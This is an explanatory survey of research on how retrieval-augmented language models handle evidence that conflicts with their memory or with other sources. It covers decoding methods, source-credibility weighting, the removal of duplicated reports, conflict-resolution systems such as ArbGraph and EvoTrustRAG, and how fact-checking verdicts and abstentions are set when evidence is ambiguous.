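*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) examines what models do when a document contradicts an answer they learned in training. They adopted the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose openly counterfactual statements seem to be easier to reject. GPT and Claude models kept their original answers most often, while Gemini's results were closer to those of the open models.

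Models that mentioned the conflict in their explanation were much more likely to keep the remembered answer. Both could result from the model being more confident in that answer, so this doesn't prove that mentioning a conflict makes a model more resistant. For Gemini and the two open models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the explanation written for the user. A user could therefore receive the document's answer without learning that it contradicted what the model remembered.

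The psychology dataset misled the models most, and it was also where they mentioned conflicts least. Plausible errors are apparently more likely to change the answer and less likely to trigger a warning.

### Intent-Guided Decoding

An instruction to be sceptical reduces overrides but can still leave many. In August 2026, Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on CounterFact, a dataset in which they paired each question with a misleading context. The model answered 92.8% correctly from memory. When given the context, it answered only 36.0% correctly, even with an instruction to be sceptical. Across five models and three datasets of this kind, 57.9% of answers repeated the error in the context and 25.8% were correct.

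The instruction may fail because it tells the model what to do in a conflict but gives it no separate record of what it would have answered without the document. Jin and colleagues' method, Intent-Guided Decoding, produces such a record and uses it while the model writes. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method calculates these probabilities in three ways, which the researchers call branches:

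- The user branch receives the original prompt, with the question, the instruction and all the documents.
- The context branch receives a short passage from the documents and has to answer from it.
- The memory branch receives only the question. It averages the results of three differently worded closed-book prompts, so that one unlucky wording has less influence.

Before the model writes its final answer, a filter compares short answers from the context and memory branches. It returns the memory answer immediately if the answers to the three closed-book prompts largely agree, the memory branch assigns its own answer at least three times the likelihood of the context answer, and the user branch does not favour the context answer. The likelihoods are adjusted for length so that short answers have no advantage.

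If the filter does not apply, the method corrects the probability of each candidate token *v*:

*p*_final(*v*) ∝ *p*_user(*v*) × [*p*_context(*v*) / *p*_memory(*v*)]^λ

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A positive λ moves the answer towards the documents, a negative λ moves it towards memory, and λ = 0 leaves the user branch unchanged. The method calculates λ again for each token:

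λ = λ_max × *g* × (2π − 1) × *q*

Here λ_max is the strongest correction allowed. The gate *g* rises from 0 to 1 with the disagreement between the context and memory branches, so the method does nothing where they agree. The preference for the documents, π, starts at 0.9 under a document-first instruction and 0.3 under a sceptical one, then shifts towards whichever branch is more confident. The factor *q* measures how reliable the favoured source appears. This depends mainly on whether the short passage supports the answer, for the documents, or whether the three closed-book answers agree, for memory.

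Suppose a user asks whether Paul Pogba quit international football, and the search returns only the false report that he did. The probabilities below are invented, and λ is −0.5.

| Next token | User branch | Context branch | Memory branch | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For "Yes", the calculation is 0.60 × (0.90/0.20)^−0.5 ≈ 0.28, and for "No" it is 0.40 × (0.10/0.80)^−0.5 ≈ 1.13. Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.20 for "Yes" and 0.80 for "No", so the model now answers "No". With λ = +0.5, the probability of "Yes" would have risen to 0.90.

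### What the method gains and loses

The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B under the sceptical instruction. The context supports the right answer in the first three datasets and a wrong one in the last three.

| Dataset | Context | Memory only | Ordinary RAG | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ | Right | 37.2 | 74.2 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA | Right | 65.6 | 90.2 | 85.6 |
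| SQuAD | Right | 31.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 |
| ConflictBank | Misleading | 61.2 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| NQ-Swap | Misleading | 91.5 | 42.0 | 77.0 |
| CounterFact | Misleading | 92.8 | 36.0 | 89.4 |

With misleading contexts, the method restored most of the accuracy that ordinary RAG had lost, an average gain of about 44 points. With correct contexts, it scored 3 to 6 points lower than ordinary RAG, about 5 on average, because it sometimes chose the model's wrong remembered answer over a correct document. If real searches resembled these datasets, the method would raise overall accuracy whenever more than about one question in ten came with misleading evidence.

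The method can only recover correct answers that the model can already produce from memory. On CounterFact, Mistral 7B scored 73.0% from memory, 11.4% with ordinary RAG and 47.8% with the method, a much weaker recovery than Qwen's. The memory branch also has to be stable. When Jin and colleagues used one closed-book prompt instead of three, Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy with misleading contexts fell from 73.7% to 54.5%.

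When asked to reason explicitly about which source to trust, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 10.8% across the six datasets, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RAG. It did poorly even where the context was right, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the prompt or answer format as well as misplaced trust.

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for longer answers that checks the documents before the model writes. The system compares statements across the documents, then either keeps a consistent set that several sources support or blocks retrieval and lets the model answer from memory. In the paper's tests, it restored much of the factual accuracy lost to polluted evidence. But like Intent-Guided Decoding, it needs the model's memory to be reliable.

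### When the memory is out of date

In Jin and colleagues' datasets of misleading contexts, the original answer always counts as right and the one in the context as wrong. A method that favours the model's memory will therefore score well on them. For recent events, however, the model's memory is often wrong and the document right.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the example that Argentina's men are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final and false afterwards. A model trained before that final would probably answer "Argentina" with high confidence to all three closed-book prompts. Intent-Guided Decoding treats confident, consistent answers as a sign of reliability, so it could replace a correct new report with an outdated answer. Jin and colleagues did not test such cases.

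Models may be especially likely to give outdated answers about well-known subjects. *Memory vs. Context?* covers 31 models and reports that models tend to favour memorised answers more when they are larger or when the question is about a better-known subject, although the pattern varies between model families. The world champions, for example, are very well known, but the answer can change every four years.

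*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on claims about facts that had changed after their training. Excluding cases where a model declined to answer, search raised accuracy by between 27.0 points (Qwen3-8B) and 42.1 points (gpt-oss-120b). A model that strongly preferred its memory to retrieved evidence could lose much of that gain.

Open models sometimes gave outdated answers to sports questions even after searching. This happened in 53 of 262 answers based on the short previews in the search results, but in only 1 of 48 answers that cited a page the model had opened. The models chose which pages to open, so easier questions could explain part of the difference.

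A system could compare a claim's date with the model's knowledge cutoff and rely less on the model's memory for newer claims. Intent-Guided Decoding does not use dates, and it takes its starting preference between memory and retrieved evidence from the user's instruction alone.

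## How should a system decide between sources that disagree?

When retrieved documents contradict one another, a system can count the sources on each side, give credible sources more weight, prefer the newest document, or work out why the documents differ. Counting fails when many pages repeat the same error. Weighting fails when a trusted source makes a mistake or the credibility ratings are poor. Preferring the newest document works for facts that have changed, such as who holds an office, but a false report can be newer than the true one it contradicts. Working out why the documents differ takes more computation, and the documents may not contain enough information.

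To decide between sources that disagree, a system needs to know how reliable they are and whether they are independent, not just how many support each answer. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *r*, sources make their errors independently, and both answers seemed equally likely at first. Each source then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *r*/(1 − *r*). An outlet that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1. Three sources that are right 70% of the time give (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, so the system should side with the single outlet. Four such sources give about 30 to 1 and should outweigh it. But if all four copied the same report, they count as one source, and their odds are only 2.3 to 1.

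### CONFACT: claims with evidence on both sides

Ge and colleagues built the CONFACT dataset (IJCAI 2025) to test how models handle such conflicts. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had clearly rated true or false, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from a similar collection, FactCheckQA. GPT-4 judged three times whether each page from the Google search supported or refuted the claim, using only the web address, then the page's text, and then the text with written reasoning. The majority judgment became the page's label. For 611 claims, about 19%, the search had returned at least one supporting page and one refuting page.

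Human annotators then checked pairs of pages, one from each side. Two people judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed a conflict for 287 of the 611 claims, so GPT-4 probably misread some of the other pages. The task was also hard for people, whose agreement was 0.586 out of 1.

Majority voting with Llama 3.1 reached about 80% accuracy on the 611 claims but a macro-F1 of only 46, because the model answered "No" to nearly every claim. The other two models tested, Qwen-2 and Mistral, did the same. On the 287 claims with confirmed conflicts, all three models scored 82.9% accuracy and 49.1 macro-F1, which corresponds to accepting 2 of 51 true claims and rejecting all 236 false ones.

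With voting, the models rejected nearly every true claim, probably because they answered "No" whenever a single passage failed to confirm the claim, so missing confirmation counted as a vote against it. Ge and colleagues explain that voting amplifies misinformation when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones, but that alone can't explain so many rejections.

### When many sites repeat one report

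*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how often news outlets publish the same text. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, the study's software linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or licensed content.

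They then asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, which the models could not check from memory. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted as true. For the fourth column, the models were given a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with a note | Three differently worded reports |
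|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

Two extra copies changed most of the two smaller models' verdicts, and the note had no significant effect on those models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most single reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, since counting the three copies as one source should have produced about the same verdicts as a single report.

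The documents in this experiment all agreed. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested what repetition does when sources conflict. They gave 13 open models contradictory tables about fictional people, places and organisations, each with an invented source. To isolate the effect of the source, they measured how much adding the source labels changed the probability of an answer. Most models favoured governments over newspapers, and both over individuals or social media accounts.

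Repetition reversed this order. When two social media accounts gave the same information in separate tables, all 13 models preferred it to the government's version, with an average shift of 34 points. Showing one account's table twice produced a shift of 30 points. But when one table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text, and the number of sources had little effect.

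Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repeated tables, and added a prompt about credibility. This reduced the shift in conflicts between governments and social media from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

Another remedy is to remove copies before the model reads the evidence. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. This reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% when the reports were copies, and to 14% when a model had reworded them. It also reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. The method also worked with Llama 3.2, but that model's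 acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

Reworded copies are hard to find because they share few phrases with the original. The researchers therefore treated a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, figures and quotations were absent from an earlier report. This method caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, since journalists usually add details of their own. It also cannot detect outlets that coordinate on a false story without copying each other.

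Simply requiring two independent groups of reports was much less effective. In a simulation, the detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, but it had a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies. Any missed copy counted as a second source, so the rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one source.

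### Three places to use credibility

To weigh sources by credibility, a system needs ratings. Ge and colleagues took theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates the accuracy and political bias of news outlets. In some experiments, a language model wrote descriptions of the outlets that MBFC did not cover. They tried using this information at three stages:

- In filtering, the system discards documents from outlets with low credibility before it selects passages.
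- In ranking, it scores each passage as *s* = *s*_rel + β*s*_cred, where *s*_rel is the passage's relevance, *s*_cred is its outlet's credibility and β is 0.8. A stricter version first converts the credibility score to 0 or 1.
- In answering, it places a description of the outlet next to each passage and lets the model decide how much to trust it.

The table gives results in per cent for the 611 claims, using only MBFC's own ratings. In the last two rows, the model had to explain the contradictions before answering or, when it had no ratings, give a rationale first.

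| Where the system used credibility | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, macro-F1 | Mistral, accuracy | Mistral, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.4 | 66.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Filtering | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 71.0 |
| Ranking | 67.8 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Ranking, strict version | 68.1 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| Answering | 73.2 | 68.0 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Nowhere, with reasoning | 77.6 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
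| Answering, with reasoning | 78.1 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

Ge and colleagues' published results show smaller gains from source information than the 10 points of macro-F1 they state for Llama and the 5 points of accuracy they state for Mistral. When the models answered directly, source descriptions added about two points to both measures and gave Llama 11 more correct verdicts and Mistral 14. Llama's highest macro-F1 with any use of credibility was 69.3, only 0.8 points above its score with reasoning but no ratings. GPT-4o mini, which Ge and colleagues tested with reasoning, gained five correct verdicts.

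The gains were somewhat larger on the 287 claims with confirmed conflicts. Mistral's macro-F1 with reasoning rose from 68.0 to 72.4, and Llama's without reasoning rose from 63.8 to 66.5. Source information therefore seems to help a little, but most of the errors remain.

Credibility information probably helped most at the answering stage because the model still had the passage and the full description of the outlet. A description can mention an outlet's owner or failed fact-checks, which a single score leaves out. The model can also compare the outlet's general record with what the passage contains, such as a document or a first-hand denial.

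Ranking by credibility can replace useful evidence with reliable but irrelevant text. In an invented example, a tabloid article about the claim has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, while a respected newspaper's article on a related subject has a relevance of 0.5 and a credibility of 0.9. The formula gives the tabloid 1.06 and the newspaper 1.22, so the newspaper ranks higher although its article does not address the claim.

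Filtering with MBFC's ratings changed the number of correct verdicts by one for each model in the table. With automatic ratings added, Llama gave 26 fewer correct verdicts than it did without filtering, and Mistral gave 13 fewer. One likely reason is that the automatic ratings were often wrong. When Ge and colleagues tested their method on outlets with known ratings of low, medium or high, it was right 70% of the time.

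Even with accurate ratings, filtering can remove counter-evidence, because an unreliable outlet sometimes publishes the page that settles a claim. For example, a filter that excluded tabloids would discard The Sun's apology for its story about Paul Pogba. Ge and colleagues add that a model may need to see the misleading report alongside the reliable one to recognise what is in dispute.

### Who rates the sources?

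CONFACT's annotators also rated how credible each source was, and they tended to trust familiar types of outlet. They rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better, but also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that MBFC had flagged as unreliable. MBFC's raters have more experience, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in MBFC's ratings carries over to their system. MBFC also gives an outlet the same rating for every subject and period, although the outlet may report sport well and medicine badly.

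Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can influence institutions and that members of a marginalised group may know more about their own situation than an official body does.

Automatic ratings cover more outlets but can introduce errors. For each unrated outlet, Ge and colleagues' system ran 42 Google queries, and a model summarised the results. One question was whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. Full Fact's data supported the correct answer, "Yes", while a page from Tax Research UK suggested "No". The automatic summary wrongly described Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model followed it.

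A small test did not settle whether source information improves people's judgement. Four language-technology researchers each judged ten claims from a set of 20. They were right 49.5% of the time without source information, 50.3% with MBFC's ratings and 48.5% when automatic descriptions filled the gaps in those ratings. If each condition had 40 judgements, a single judgement changed the score by 2.5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to mean anything. The evaluators often answered "unsure", which helps explain the low scores.

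Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, replace human raters with cross-checking. Their system, RA-RAG, puts test questions to each source separately. It first gives every source the same weight and takes a vote on each question. It then estimates a source's reliability *w* as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring questions the source could not answer. With *N* sources, each gets a new weight *v* = *Nw* − 1, and the system repeats the vote until the weights settle.

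One example used six sources to answer when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and the others gave no answer. A plain majority vote produced the wrong answer, 2018. The two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the source for 2017 had 0.89. The formula gives them weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the weighted vote produced the correct answer, 2017.

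In a test with nine sources, the accuracy of plain voting fell sharply once more than four were mostly false, while RA-RAG remained much more accurate. The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their statements through Google News. All three estimates were within eight points of the share of statements that human checkers had found true. Some of the search results may have been published fact-checks, which would make the task easier.

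Asking every source separately takes many model calls, so RA-RAG normally consults the most reliable ones until four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the number of calls per question from 1,000 to about 9 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Cross-checking can fail when most sources share an error. The first vote counts all sources equally, so the one source that is right may get a lower reliability rating for disagreeing. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source could suddenly publish many false statements, for instance after someone hacks its account. Its high rating would give those statements more weight until the system updated its estimates. A rating describes a source's past record, so a system still needs to examine the evidence behind each new report.

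### ArbGraph: settling contradictions before writing

Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ArbGraph*, describe a system that judges competing statements by their links to other statements and uses no source ratings. FactCorrector, the graph-based system described earlier, checks a draft, whereas ArbGraph settles conflicts between documents before the model writes anything. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the retrieved documents into atomic facts, and the system drops those with little connection to the question.
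2. The system merges facts that state the same thing, so that paraphrases do not look like independent confirmation.
3. A model compares facts with similar meanings and labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neutral. These links form a graph.
4. In each round, the system selects up to three contradictions. A model reads both facts with the facts that support them, chooses one, and indicates whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, the chosen fact gains credibility and the other loses it.
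5. After the last round, the system gives the answering model only the facts whose credibility is at least 0.3.

The system chooses contradictions by the score

*I* = (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)/(1 + |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ|)

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the credibility of the two facts. Two facts at 0.8 score 1.6, while facts at 0.8 and 0.4 score about 0.86, so the system first settles conflicts between facts that both look credible.

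Each decision raises the winning fact's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.8 and lowers the losing fact's by the same amount. If both facts start at a probability of 0.5, the winner rises to 0.69 and the loser falls to 0.31. This is just above the limit, so one mistaken decision can't remove the losing fact. It drops out only if it loses again, which takes it to 0.17.

Some contradictions disappear once a system separates the statements. One test question was about the United States' relationship to the East Asia Summit. According to the documents, the country joined in 2011 and its president skipped a meeting in 2017. Plain RAG answered that the United States was not a member. ArbGraph distinguished membership from attendance and answered correctly.

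Niu and colleagues tested ArbGraph on long answers, using Qwen3-4B and five Wikipedia documents per question. On the LongFact benchmark, its answers contained 83.3% of the reference facts, compared with 63.5% for plain RAG and 79.2% for the best alternative. Without the graph, the figure was 66.1%. On another benchmark, RAGChecker, the retrieved documents supported 53.8% of the statements in ArbGraph's answers, compared with 32.2% for plain RAG, so nearly half still lacked support.

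These results do not show how well ArbGraph would judge a contested claim. Wikipedia contains fewer deliberate falsehoods than the open web, and the tests did not require verdicts. If several sites published differently worded versions of a false story, some might remain separate after the merging step and appear to support one another. The extra steps also require more computation and time. Niu and colleagues limit the number of comparisons and decisions but report no running times.

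### EvoTrustRAG: outdated or wrong?

Documents can disagree because a fact has changed, and then both may be right for their time. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrustRAG*, give the example of a 2015 medical guideline that recommends 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline that recommends 100 mg. The newer guideline may be a genuine revision, but someone could also have invented it, complete with a recent date. Their system looks for evidence that distinguishes these possibilities:

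1. A model extracts facts from the documents, each with the exact text that supports it. The system groups facts that give different values for the same thing.
2. For each conflicting pair, the model scores three explanations: the value changed over time, the first value looks manipulated, or the second does.
3. The system accepts the best explanation if it scores at least 0.75 and leads the next by at least 0.25. Otherwise it marks the conflict as unresolved.
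4. If a group contains more than two values, the system removes decisions that cannot all be true together.
5. The answering model receives both values if the fact has changed, with their order in time. The system moves a value that looks manipulated to a separate block, and it keeps unresolved conflicts visible.

The score for a change over time is τ × *g*, where τ measures how clearly one value came before the other and *g* measures how clearly the text describes an event that caused the change. If the 2026 guideline describes the trial that led to the new dose, both could be 1, and so would the score. If the guideline gives only a later date, *g* might be 0.25, and the score would be far too low to accept. The score for manipulation is 1 minus the average strength of the support for a value, which depends on whether separate passages confirm the value and whether the value fits related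 facts.

Nie and colleagues tested EvoTrustRAG on 2,400 conflicts they constructed, divided equally among the three explanations and unresolved cases. Its macro-F1 was 79.1, compared with 72.2 for the best other method and 61.8 when the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose an explanation directly. EvoTrustRAG misclassified 7.4% of manipulated facts as genuine changes. This error rate rose to 16.0% when the attack included invented events, supporting details and text designed to exploit the scoring, compared with 31.2% for the next-best method.

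The benefit for final answers was smaller. EvoTrustRAG averaged 81.4% accuracy on conflicts from existing benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for plain RAG and 80.2% for FaithfulRAG, the best alternative. It also answered fewer questions than FaithfulRAG (82.7% against 89.8%) in a separate test of how it used its explanations. EvoTrustRAG needed five model calls and 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to process each conflict, but it skipped these steps for questions without conflicts.

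The constructed conflicts may be easier to classify than real ones because the researchers built each type by a fixed procedure. EvoTrustRAG cannot recover the truth if every retrieved document repeats the same false story. It ignores the reputation of sources, so it would judge the Pogba reports by their content alone. The BBC's first-hand denial might make the other report look weak, but if the two scored about the same, the system would leave the conflict unresolved.

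## What should the verdict be when the evidence is ambiguous?

EvoTrustRAG leaves some conflicts unresolved, and a fact-checking system still has to respond in those cases. It can choose the likelier side, use a label such as "not enough evidence", or abstain, which means giving no verdict. It has the same options when the evidence is relevant but too partial, vague or qualified to settle the claim.

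### Four ways evidence can fall short

In the table, the curfew and vaccination examples come from Schlichtkrull and colleagues' work on AVeriTeC. The mask example comes from Xu's *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), and the library example is invented.

| Problem | Claim | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence | No record of an earlier one |
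| Partial | A mayor closed two libraries and saved £1 million | Council minutes about the closures, but nothing about savings |
| Qualified | Face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) | A refutation for healthy people, with a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods |
| Another time or quantity | Half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February | A figure of 33% for 31 January |

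More searching might settle the curfew and library claims, but not the mask claim, because the answer depends on who is wearing the mask. The vaccination figure is for the wrong day but is still good enough to refute the claim, since a rise of 17 points overnight is very unlikely. A system that rejected all evidence with a different date would miss this refutation.

### How the labels shape the verdict

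AVeriTeC's label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers both claims that sources disagree about and claims that are true but misleading because they leave out context. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example "Alice has never lost an election", where Alice has only run unopposed. No source contradicts this claim, so a system that looks only for contradictions between documents would label it supported.

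The opposite mistake is to treat a refuted claim as having conflicting evidence. One claim in the dataset is that Poland has had no terror attacks. The annotators' guidelines cite evidence of none before 2015 and some afterwards. The correct label is "refuted", because the claim covers the whole period.

The choice between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" depends partly on convention. Many fact-checking organisations rate a claim false if nothing supports it. AVeriTeC's annotators had to use "not enough evidence" in such cases, whatever the original rating, unless the evidence made the claim unlikely. The same claim and evidence can therefore have different correct verdicts in different datasets.

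In AVeriTeC's development set, only 7.6% of claims are labelled "conflicting" and 7.0% "not enough evidence", so a system that never used either label could still reach 85.4% accuracy. Even with the annotators' own evidence, the original baseline had an F1 of only 0.15 on conflicting claims, compared with 0.74 on refuted claims. Only about 10% of its "conflicting" verdicts were right, because it often misclassified background information as a refutation.

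Datasets with only two labels, such as CONFACT and RAGuard, avoid this difficulty because a half-true claim either drops out or loses its qualification.

Models often choose a side even when they can label the evidence "conflicting". Xu gave language models the annotators' evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims with that label. The prompt described the label in detail, gave three examples and told the models not to reduce a conflict to one side. Four current models still answered "supports" or "refutes" on between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims. A panel of three models deciding by majority vote did so on 18.7%. On the mask claim, the panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

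Failure to notice the conflict only partly explains why models wrongly choose a side. Xu asked the models in a separate conversation whether the evidence had two sides. The two models that gave usable results recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side. The models also chose a side about as often when the correct label was "not enough evidence", which suggests a general reluctance to use either that label or "conflicting". But these error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has measured how well annotators agree on the "conflicting" label in particular.

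Models differ widely in how well they recognise missing evidence. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test on legal claims, Llama 3.3 70B identified only 45% of the claims that had no support in the sources. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.97 in identifying such claims.

### Report the disagreement or resolve it?

One argument for reporting a conflict is that sources can legitimately interpret the same events differently, and choosing a side hides a disagreement the user needs to know about. Xu adds that further searching can't correct a one-sided verdict if the system already has the evidence for both sides. He also cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that people kept disagreeing about what a text implied even as the researchers collected more ratings and varied the context.

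The case for resolving conflicts is that many of them have an answer. Fact-checkers had reached a clear verdict on every CONFACT claim, including the 287 with confirmed conflicts, so a system that answered "conflicting" would have been wrong each time. Almost any popular false claim has some page that supports it, so reporting every disagreement would make hoaxes look like open questions. If a user asks whether Paul Pogba quit international football, and one of the sources is his own denial, "sources disagree" is a poor answer.

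Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different conflicts. If the documents disagree because one is outdated, copied or false, the system should try to establish which one and give a verdict. If each document is right about a different group or period, the system should narrow the claim. For the mask claim, it could answer that masks do not cause hypoxia in healthy people and add the caveat about lung patients. "Conflicting" is the best verdict when nothing in the evidence explains the disagreement. Unlike a single label, a written explanation can give a verdict and still mention the opposing source.

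### When finding nothing counts against a claim

A search that finds no support for a claim is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found support for a true claim. Let *d* be the probability of finding support if the claim is true, and *f* the probability of finding apparent support if it is false. An empty search multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

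Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true and *f* is 0.05. An empty search lowers that probability to 5% if *d* is 0.95, but only to 42% if *d* is 0.3.

AVeriTeC's guidelines follow the same logic. If someone claims that Shakira is Canadian and a search finds no link to Canada, the annotator can choose "refuted", because so much information about her is available. An earlier curfew in Kenya might have left no trace online, so the right label for a claim about one is "not enough evidence". For a claim that India's central bank had banned a banknote, the annotator first established that the bank posts all its announcements on its website, then found nothing there about a ban, which is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in a general search.

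In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to scientific claims. Their system, ProClaim, answers "refute" if the evidence contradicts the claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They argue that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof, and that "refute" means there is no warrant for accepting the claim, which is weaker than calling it false. This suits a curator deciding what to include in a database, but a member of the public would probably read "refuted" as "false".

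ProClaim, published in October 2026, works in rounds:

1. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can split the claim into smaller ones, and it searches databases of scientific papers.
2. A smaller model extracts relevant facts and labels each one as supporting, refuting or neutral.
3. The system stores the facts in a file outside the model's context, with a link to the paper each came from.
4. A separate judge scores from 0 to 1 whether the stored evidence is sufficient. The search stops at 0.8 or after four rounds, and otherwise the stored facts guide the next search.
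5. The model gives the verdict "support", "refute" or "uncertain". "Uncertain" counts as an abstention.

The researchers tested it on 718 claims from five expert databases. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the experts' labels. Codex is OpenAI's general-purpose agent, and FIRE is the system that decides after each search whether to run another. The column for the more common label is calculated from the label counts.

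| Subject | Supported / refuted claims | Always the commoner label | Claude, no search | FIRE | Codex | ProClaim | ProClaim abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 38 / 63 | 62 | 63 | 75 | 86 | 80 | 12 |
| Cell communication | 184 / 121 | 60 | 53 | 50 | 74 | 78 | 5 |
| Gene regulation | 49 / 76 | 61 | 21 | 73 | 79 | 72 | 14 |
| Nuclear physics | 77 / 8 | 91 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 52 | 36 |
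| Exoplanets | 55 / 47 | 54 | 7 | 70 | 57 | 66 | 14 |

Over all 718 claims, ProClaim matched 73% of the labels and Codex 68%. Most of this lead comes from the 85 nuclear physics claims, where Codex abstained on 59%. Always answering "support" would have beaten every system on those 85 claims. ProClaim also used several times more computation than the systems compared with it.

The nuclear physics claims show that an empty search can badly mislead a system. All the systems had the same definition of "refute". FIRE matched the experts' label on about 7 of the 85 claims and abstained on about 10, so it got about 68 wrong. The experts had labeled only 8 claims "refute", so at least 60 of these errors were on claims they supported. FIRE probably found no support for many of them and treated that as refutation.

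Shallow searches caused similar errors in biology. On 406 claims, Claude matched 60.3% of the labels when it read one abstract chosen by experts and 52.2% when it read five retrieved ones. Ai and colleagues found too many "refute" verdicts in both cases. On 200 claims, ProClaim matched 77% of the labels when its trained judge decided when to stop and 65% when the prompt required all four rounds. Claude also matched more labels when it read the stored facts extracted from the papers (77%) than when it read the same papers' full texts (70%) or abstracts (65%).

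These results don't show that the rule is sound. Most of the "refute" labels have specific grounds, such as an experiment that found no effect or a supposed planet that proved to be a false positive. The dataset contains few claims that are merely undocumented. No claim has "uncertain" as its correct label, so every abstention counts as an error.

### Answering only when the evidence is sufficient

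A system can also score how well the evidence supports an answer and withhold the answer if the score is too low. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), published in May, describes such a method. For a question and a proposed answer, a small language model estimates the probability that each retrieved passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. The system then combines these estimates into measures of how much of the answer the passages cover, how strong the best support and refutation are, and how much the passages disagree. It can also include the retriever's uncertainty.

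A simple classifier turns these measures into probabilities for "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The final score is

*s* = *P*(supported) − β*u*

where *u* combines the signs of uncertainty and β sets how much they count. The system answers only if "supported" is the likeliest label and *s* reaches a threshold τ. With invented numbers, an answer with *P*(supported) = 0.6, *u* = 0.5 and β = 0.4 scores 0.4. If τ is 0.5, the system abstains, although it considers the answer more likely supported than not.

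Qiu and colleagues tested this on 4,026 examples built from questions that require facts from several passages. They removed a necessary fact, substituted irrelevant text, or changed the answer so that the passages contradicted it. The next table shows their published error rates applied to 1,000 examples. The comparison method averages the estimates for the separate passages.

| Share answered | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Share supported, SURE-RAG | Share supported, averaging |
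|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 251 | 49 | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| 50% | 320 | 180 | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| 70% | 318 | 382 | 45.4% | 46.5% |

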